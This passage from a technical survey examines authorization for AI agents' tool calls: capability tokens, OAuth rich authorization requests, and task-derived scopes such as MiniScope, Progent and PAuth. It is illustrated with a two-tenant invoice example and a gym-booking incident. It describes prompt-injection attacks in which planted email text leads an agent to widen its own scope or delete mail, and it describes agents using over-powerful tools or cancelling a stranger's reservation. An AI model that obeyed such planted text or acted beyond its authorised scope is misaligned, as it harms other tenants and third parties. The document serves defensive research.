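But SecureClaw creates a handle only after a tool has returned the data. If Ash's assistant first called get_invoice(1042) and the service allowed it, SecureClaw would create a valid handle for Birch's invoice in Ash's session. The summary would also give the model the amount Birch owed. The first lookup therefore still needs an ownership check. A developer could instead start each session with handles for the user's own invoices and accept no other identifiers, much like the indirect references that web developers once used.

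Ma and Schmid tested SecureClaw with GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly small model. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that places malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. SecureClaw reduced the share of successful attacks from 31.5% to 0.6%, but completion of ordinary tasks fell from 70% to 61%.

Handles made a bigger difference on AgentLeak, which measures whether private data escapes through an agent's output or internal messages. Data leaked in 94% of cases without a defence and in 3% with SecureClaw. Another system, Faramesh, blocked every attack on a third benchmark but leaked data on AgentLeak as often as the undefended agent, because blocking harmful actions doesn't hide data that the model has already read.

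Ma and Schmid acknowledge that SecureClaw can still fail when a broad policy allows the wrong person or record, the kind of mistake that would expose Birch's invoice.

### Tests of tokens built for agents

Several recent designs adapt capability tokens to agents. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes tokens that record who delegated a task, to whom, and within what limits. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) presents a program that issues a narrower token at each handover and checks every tool call. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues a short-lived token for each call after checking the call against a written policy.

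| Design | What its tokens limit | Main test result |
|---|---|---|
| Prakash | Tools, spending, number of handovers, time | Rejected 600 of 600 attack attempts |
| Dantuluri and Sundi | Tools, resources, the program using the token, time | A compromised agent could take 1.5 actions on average, instead of 8,100 |
| Suresh and Gao | Action, resource, purpose, session, number of calls, time | On AgentDojo, successful attacks fell from 46% to 5% with GPT-4o and from 33% to zero with GPT-5.4 |

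None of these results measures how often an agent that misreads an identifier reaches another tenant's record.

Prakash's 600 attempts repeated six kinds of attack 100 times each, and the repetitions add little, as with ScopeGate's fixed rules. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six. One of the other two involved too many handovers, and the other lacked an explanation of why an agent had delegated a task. Neither was about reaching the wrong record. *InterSAGE* (2026), which proposes another protocol, argues that Prakash's design also misses cases where an operator widens a capability.

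The permissions in Prakash's tests covered whole tools, such as search or email. A token that permits get_invoice without restricting its argument would work for either firm's invoice. The token format can carry more detailed rules, but developers would have to write them.

Dantuluri and Sundi come closer to protecting individual records, because their permissions combine a tool with a resource. They simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker had taken over an agent working on part of a larger task. With a broad shared credential, the agent could take all 8,100 actions in the simulated system, but with narrow tokens it could take only those its subtask allowed. The simulation shows how much narrow permissions can help, but not whether developers would make them that narrow in practice.

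Their program also rejected 200,000 forged tokens. This suggests that the code has no basic errors, but any sound signature check would almost certainly reject random strings. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on similar principles.

Suresh and Gao tested their design with real models and also examined where a call's arguments came from. For instance, a banking agent can pay a recipient named in the user's request, but not one that appears only in an untrusted document. This helps against planted text but doesn't check ownership. If Ash's bookkeeper pasted "1042" into a request by mistake, the number would pass because it came from a trusted source. In their example payment policy, the resource is bank transfers in general, so the token's resource field wouldn't distinguish one account from another.

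In smaller tests, Suresh and Gao's system rejected all nine attempts to exceed delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. Those checks would help keep Ash's and Birch's assistants apart. But the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that agents completed fell by 3 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7 with GPT-5.4. Some of the attacks that still worked with GPT-4o used arguments that the policy didn't restrict. Suresh and Gao leave attackers who adapt to the defence to future work.

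### Leaks, revocation and existing services

Tokens leak easily from agents because prompts, conversation histories and logs all store text. Keeping the token outside the model's view removes much of this risk. The token can also be restricted to a particular holder. In Dantuluri and Sundi's design, a stolen token fails unless the program presenting it also has the right cryptographic identity. They confirmed that an attacker who can present that identity can use the token.

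That wouldn't necessarily separate Ash from Birch. If one server runs both firms' assistants under a single identity, a token that leaks from Birch's session into Ash's would still come from the right program. The service should therefore also tie the token to the user and session, as SecureClaw does with its handles. Short lifetimes help too, but Prakash notes that an attacker can reuse a captured token until it expires.

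Another common objection is that capabilities can't be revoked. Miller and colleagues answer it with a method that dates from 1974. Instead of giving Ash's outside accountant direct access to the invoices, the service provides a capability for an intermediary that forwards requests. When the accountant leaves, the service tells the intermediary to stop forwarding them. The accountant still has the capability, but it and any copies the accountant passed on no longer work. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro argue that earlier "proofs" that capability systems couldn't revoke access relied on too limited an analysis.

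With macaroons, the service can similarly keep each token's key in a database and delete it to cancel the token, or require fresh proof that the user still has access. Prakash mostly relies on tokens that expire in under an hour, which avoids checking a central list but could leave the accountant with access until the token expires. Immediate revocation requires some part of the system to check current information on every request, which loses part of the convenience of a token that a service can verify on its own.

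Search is harder to fit into a capability system. If the assistant asks for Ash's overdue invoices, the service has to return a capability for each result. By Birgisson and colleagues' Python timings, creating 1,000 macaroons with two limits each would take only about 0.13 seconds. But even Prakash's compact tokens take 356 bytes each, so 1,000 of them would add about 356,000 characters to the model's input, most of which could be avoided by using short handles instead.

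A bigger problem is that a search can return the wrong capabilities. If the search doesn't filter by tenant, the service will issue valid tokens for Birch's invoices, and every later token check will pass. The ownership check has to happen before the service issues a token. The same applies when the bookkeeper types an invoice number, because some software has to turn that number into a capability.

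*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes software that quarantines each new resource an agent obtains during a task, such as a cloud server or login credential. The software determines what the resource actually allows and gives the agent a handle to it only if that fits the task's limits. In a test with 18 prepared cases, both legitimate requests succeeded and none of the 16 unsafe ones started an unauthorized program. A similar step could check the owner of every search result before the agent sees it, though Zhu and Wang didn't test that use.

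Most existing services accept plain identifiers, and developers have few common standards to follow. In slides on macaroons, Madden (2024) lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them and calls the library most people use quirky. Dantuluri and Sundi found that MCP's authorization rules don't require permissions to narrow when one agent delegates to another.

A gateway can add tokens without changing the service behind it. Suresh and Gao do this by putting their checks around existing MCP tools. The gateway verifies the token, then sends the service an ordinary request with a plain invoice number. Like any gateway, it fails if the assistant can bypass it, for instance by running code that has the service credential.

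## Can an agent's permissions be derived from its task?

Suppose Ash's bookkeeper asks the assistant to summarize Ash's unpaid invoices. The assistant needs to read those invoices. It shouldn't read Birch's, and it doesn't need Ash's payroll, even if the bookkeeper has access to it. An ownership check blocks access to Birch's invoices but not to the payroll. To block both, software also has to work out what the task needs. The result is a task-derived scope, a set of permissions that fits the task and expires with it.

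For a user $u$, a task $t$ and a tool call $c$, the aim is

$$\text{allow}(u, t, c) \iff c \in \text{Permitted}(u) \ \text{ and } \ c \in \text{Needed}(t)$$

| Record | May the user read it? | Does the task need it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash's unpaid invoice 1041 | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Ash's payroll | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Birch's invoice 1042 | No | No | Refuse |

Neither condition can replace the other. If the bookkeeper pastes "1042" into the request by mistake, the task as written requires Birch's invoice, and only the ownership check will block access to it. In the hotel experiment, agents tried to access data that the user had a right to see but the task didn't require, and the ownership check allowed it.

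OpenFGA's *task based authorization* describes a way to run both checks. Developers treat each task as a principal with its own permissions, which can cover a whole project or a single ticket. The application then separately checks that the user and the task have access to the record. These permissions can cover individual invoices, but some software still has to decide which invoices to list for the task. The accounting service already stores who owns each invoice, but no one stores a list of the records needed for a task described in ordinary English.

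### What OAuth scopes leave out

Apps that use OAuth usually request access through scopes, which are named permissions such as "invoices:read". That scope specifies an action and a kind of record, but not which records. It would keep the assistant out of payroll records if the accounting service has a separate scope for them. But a token with "invoices:read" would let the assistant read invoice 1042 as well as 1041 unless the service also checks ownership.

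Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define an extension, known as RFC 9396, for requests that plain scopes can't express. Their examples include transferring 45 euros to a particular merchant, and reading one directory while writing to one file. The app sends a structured description of the access it wants, which can include an "identifier" field for a specific resource. A request for Ash's invoice might look like this:

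```
{
  "type": "invoice_access",
  "actions": ["read"],
  "identifier": "1041"
}
```

The authorization server prompts the user to approve the request and attaches the approved details to the token. If the accounting service enforces those details, the token can't be used to open invoice 1042.

Developers still have to write these requests carefully. An object grants every combination of the values it lists, so a request to read and write contacts and photos grants all four combinations. An agent that should only read contacts and write photos needs two objects. Each service also defines what its own fields mean, and there is no standard way to tell whether one request asks for more than another. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) notes that the standard doesn't define how servers should publish descriptions of each type of detail, so developers have to agree on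 these in advance. The draft proposes a way to publish them.

The bigger difficulty is that the assistant doesn't know which invoices are unpaid until it looks. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond OAuth* that RFC 9396 therefore in effect requires approval for every call, because each value has to be known when the user gives permission. This seems too strong for the invoice example, since the standard lets a service add its own fields, which could include "status: unpaid". The argument is more convincing for their example of paying a quarter of a bank balance, because another company's server supplies the balance only after the user has given permission.

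RFC 9396 also doesn't explain how to derive permissions from a task. *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes that the app send a structured description of the task, including its goal, resources and constraints. The authorization server converts this into RFC 9396 authorization details, which the user approves once. Every token for the task must stay within the approved limits, and widening them requires a new approval. The proposal is an individual draft that leaves the method of deriving permissions to each server and the evaluation of individual actions to a separate layer.

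### Permissions that stop at tools and actions

Agents aren't good at limiting themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed over 30% of the time. Several research groups have therefore tried to calculate the limits outside the agent.

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, start from the scopes that services already offer. The agent first submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make. MiniScope then looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan, where a scope costs more if it permits more kinds of call. With $x_v = 1$ if it selects scope $v$ and 0 otherwise, it solves

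$$\min \sum_v \text{cost}(v)\, x_v \quad \text{so that, for every planned call } c, \quad \sum_{v \text{ permits } c} x_v \geq 1$$

The user can refuse the selected scopes or allow them once, for the session, or permanently. MiniScope then blocks any call outside the approved scopes. It also holds the user's credentials, so the agent can't use them directly.

This calculation is difficult because 24 of Google Calendar's 37 kinds of call can run under several alternative scopes. When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to do it, leading commercial models found the set of permissions that granted the least access 70–83% of the time, and open-weight models did so 20–34% of the time. Among the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, they also found six that requested more permissions than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only to read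 emails but requested permissions that also covered changing and deleting them.

MiniScope doesn't distinguish between individual records. It ranks a scope as broader if it permits more kinds of call, so it treats two scopes that permit the same calls on different records as identical. For example, it merges Google's scope for reading events on public calendars with the one for reading events on calendars the user owns. For the invoice task, it would select "invoices:read", which covers both 1041 and 1042. Zhu and colleagues state that they don't protect against the right call with the wrong arguments. They chose not to set permissions for each resource because users who are asked about every one might approve everything without reading.

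There may not be a single narrowest set of scopes for a task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their solution is unique. Suppose one scope permits reading invoices and customer contacts, while another permits reading invoices and bank payments. Either would cover the invoice task, and neither is narrower. The choice then depends on whether contacts or payments are more sensitive, which can't be determined by counting permitted calls.

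*Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani et al., 2025) describes a system that matches tasks to tools by meaning. A trusted proxy records the user's request and sends it to the authorization server. Each time the agent requests a tool, the server uses a language model to check whether the tool's description fits the task.

The test used GPT-4o on invented tasks for real MCP servers. The last column is an estimate from the published accuracy figures, which imply that the test had roughly equal numbers of needed and unneeded tools.

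| Tools the task needs | Correct decisions | Needed tools refused | Unneeded tools approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 96% | 1% | About 7% |
| Two | 86% | 18% | About 10% |
| Three | 72% | 43% | About 13% |

An agent usually needs all of its tools to finish a task, so a single refusal can stop it. If the model approves each of three needed tools 57% of the time and the decisions are independent, it approves all three only about 19% of the time ($0.57^3$). On a second dataset, where the tasks described each step more explicitly, the model refused only 14% of needed tools in three-tool tasks. Part of the problem was therefore that people's requests often don't mention the steps involved. A newer model might do better, but it would still be approving whole tools, so approval for get_invoice would cover every invoice.

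### Scopes that reach individual values

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that can restrict both which tools an agent calls and what arguments it passes. A rule might allow get_invoice only when the invoice number is 1041. Before the agent starts, a language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and the list of tools. Ordinary software then checks every call and blocks any that no rule allows.

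The model can propose new rules as the agent learns more. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, Progent applies a new policy $P'$ automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

A logical constraint solver, rather than a language model, checks whether the new rules are broader. If they would allow any additional call, Progent asks for approval. For the invoice task, the first policy might allow the assistant to list unpaid invoices and open any invoice. After seeing the list, the model could limit which invoices the assistant can open to those listed, without asking for approval.

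Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Agents on both benchmarks completed ordinary tasks about as often as before. Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who approved every request for broader rules. When a person reviewed the rules properly, no AgentDojo attacks succeeded.

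However, these results provide little evidence about unauthorized reads. In the AgentDojo tests, a general policy always allowed read-only tools that the researchers considered non-sensitive. This is a sensible way to avoid blocking useful work, but opening an invoice might well count as a non-sensitive read. Progent's check for broader rules also compares each new policy only with the one it replaces. If the first policy lets the assistant open any invoice, a call for invoice 1042 will pass until an update narrows the rule.

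Sharma and colleagues go further and try to authorize only the exact calls that a task implies. In their system, PAuth, the work proceeds as follows:

1. The user signs the text of the task, and each service involved receives a copy.
2. A language model at each service translates the task into a short program in a restricted language.
3. Ordinary software extracts from the program a description of the calls that the service should expect.
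4. As the agent works, each service signs its results, so that the next service can verify where a value came from.

For example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from a Chase account. If Citi signs a balance of $1,200, Chase accepts a payment of $300. If the agent tries to pay $301 or send the money to someone else, Chase asks the user first.

The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks, mostly adapted from AgentDojo, and it stopped all 634 calls that departed from those tasks. With the original wording, PAuth let the agent complete 71 tasks without interruption and asked the user about the other 29, which were vague or referred to the contents of a file. After the researchers added the missing details to those 29, all 100 tasks ran without interruption. Completing every task without interruption therefore depends on users, or agents acting for them, writing unusually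 complete instructions.

In the invoice task, PAuth could require every invoice number to come from the accounting service's signed list of Ash's unpaid invoices. That would catch the error if an assistant misread 1041 as 1042. But the design depends on each service's own data being correct. If the list wrongly included Birch's invoice, the service would sign the list and later accept that invoice. PAuth also requires every participating service to see the text of the user's task, which some users may not want.

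| System | Narrowest limit | Who or what writes it | Needed calls blocked | Needless calls allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniScope | Group of actions | Solver, from the agent's plan, with user approval | None, if the plan is complete and the user approves | Any call within an approved scope |
| El Helou and colleagues | Tool | Language model at the authorization server | 1–43% of needed tools in their own tests | About 7–13% of unneeded tools |
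| Progent | Argument value | Language model, from the task, with approval for broader rules | Few, since task completion barely changed | 1.0% and 3.9% of attacks succeeded |
| PAuth | Argument value, including calculated ones | Language model at each service, from the signed task | 29 of 100 tasks needed approval as first worded, none when reworded | None of 634 |

The figures in the last two columns aren't directly comparable, because each group measured something different on tasks it chose itself. None of the tests included a credential that could reach several tenants' records.

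### When a model writes its own limits

All of these systems use a language model to write either the limits or the plan that determines them. Mellafe Zuvic objects that a model writing its own scope would be circular, because text that corrupts the call could also corrupt the scope. For example, an email that tells the assistant to open the payroll could also lead it to add payroll access to its own scope, and the call would then pass the check. ScopeGate avoids this by not letting a model write any part of its policy, even long before the agent runs.

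The objection applies to honest mistakes too. An assistant that misreads 1041 as 1042 and then writes its own scope will permit itself to open 1042. A separate model that works from the original request is less likely to make the same mistake, although it can't catch the error if the bookkeeper typed the wrong number.

The usual reply is to set the limits before the agent reads anything untrusted. Progent derives its initial policy only from the user's request and the tool list. When Shi and colleagues kept that policy fixed, AgentDojo attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 39.9% without a defence. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) takes a similar approach for coding agents with CapScope, which sets a ceiling on permissions for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available. If the agent delegates part of the work, the other agent's permissions must fall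 within that ceiling.

This answers the objection only if the user's request contains no one else's instructions. Zhu and colleagues warn that users may paste text from a web page or a customer's message into a request without noticing that it contains instructions. A tool's description can also carry such instructions, because the tool's publisher usually writes it and the model reads it when deciding what to allow.

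Early limits can also be too narrow. If the bookkeeper asks the assistant to do whatever is on Monday's to-do list, the permissions it needs aren't known until it has opened the list. Its permissions then have to expand because of something it read, which an attacker would want to exploit.

At that point, most designs ask the user. Zhu and colleagues describe an agent that has permission to read a user's Gmail and finds an email telling it to add a deletion to its plan. MiniScope calculates the permissions for the corrupted plan and asks the user to grant full access to Gmail. The calculation provides no protection here, so stopping the deletion depends on whether the user finds the request strange.

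Users will find it harder to stay alert if they see many such prompts. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18–60% of user requests, depending on how cautious the user was. Progent needed approval for only 6% of its policy updates on AgentDojo, but that figure might be higher if read-only tools weren't always allowed. A prompt also has to give the user enough information to decide. For example, "Open invoice 1042?" is little use to a bookkeeper who doesn't know whose invoice that is.

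Progent did well on AgentDojo even when the user approved everything, so the planted text must usually have failed to mislead the model that writes Progent's policies. But the benchmark's attacks are designed to mislead an agent, not the model that writes its policy. Shi and colleagues also tested an attack adapted to Progent and report that Progent still substantially reduced its success.

Another option is to let a model choose only within limits that people have set. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, combines a fixed ceiling on each role's permissions with a classifier that narrows them for the task and a list of prohibited permission combinations. McGuinness suggests that an industry could agree on standard task types with matching permission templates. For example, an accounting firm could write an "unpaid invoice summary" template that always takes the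 tenant from the login session. A corrupted model might then choose the wrong template, but it couldn't create one that opened Birch's books. This seems a reasonable compromise for routine work, where the same few tasks recur, but much less useful for a general assistant.

None of these replies deals with harmful calls that stay within the scope. If planted text causes the assistant to read a different one of Ash's unpaid invoices, the call looks like part of the task. As Siu and colleagues point out, an access list can't determine which content caused a call.

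### Who can install each defence

Only the accounting service's developers can add an ownership check to it, and until they do, Ash's assistant may be able to open invoice 1042. But whoever runs the assistant can keep it from sending certain calls, even ones the service would accept.

| Defence | Who has to install it | Effect if the service doesn't check ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership check | The service | Fixes the flaw for every caller |
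| RFC 9396 details | The authorization server and the service | Helps only if the service enforces the named records |
| Matching by El Helou and colleagues | The authorization server, with a proxy for the agent | Limits tools but not records |
| MiniScope | Whoever runs the agent | Limits actions but not records |
| Progent | The agent's developer or user | Can block the wrong record if its rules name the right ones |
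| PAuth | The service, or a trusted proxy in front of it | Can stop calls that the task doesn't imply |

Mellafe Zuvic lists three places where an operator can put such a check: inside the agent's application, in a small proxy on the same machine, or in a central gateway. Progent also has a version that sends the agent's traffic through a proxy, so users can add it without changing the agent's code. That version can't control tools built into the agent, because their calls never reach the proxy.

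An operator's limits protect other people only from that operator's agent. If Ash restricts its assistant, Birch is safer from that assistant but not from the service's other customers or from someone who sends requests without an agent. Birch can't impose these limits on Ash's assistant and probably won't know whether Ash has. Ash also has little incentive to set them, since it would have to deal with the extra prompts and failed tasks while much of the benefit would go to Birch. An ownership check in the service protects every tenant from every caller, so narrower agent scopes are a poor reason for a service to postpone that check.

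### What a scope would have changed at the gym

In the gym case, the booking service had no working ownership check on cancellations, and the user, Andrew Bird, couldn't have added one. Limiting his own agent to permissions derived from its task might still have saved the stranger's place on the waiting list.

If Bird's request was only to book classes, a scope covering searches, bookings and waiting lists would have been enough. That scope excludes cancellations, so even a system that restricts only tools and actions could have blocked the agent. But a useful booking assistant also needs to cancel its user's own classes. If the scope allowed any cancellation, the agent could have removed the stranger. Preventing that would have required a rule on the argument, such as allowing cancellations only for reservations under Bird's user identifier.

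Either rule would work only if the software could recognize a cancellation. If the agent used a general tool, such as a browser or a command line, a scope that allowed the tool would also have allowed the cancellation. The operator would have needed software that examined each web request, or a booking tool that had a separate function for cancellations and was the agent's only route to the gym's website.

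The disputed order of events also affects what the scope would have allowed. If the agent cancelled the reservation before Bird asked about moving up, a scope based on the booking request should have excluded the cancellation. If he asked first, a model writing the scope might have concluded that moving him up required removing someone else, and permitted it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request can lead to overly broad rules. A system that asked Bird for approval might have done better, but a prompt that read only "Allow the agent to manage reservations?" would have given him no reason to refuse.
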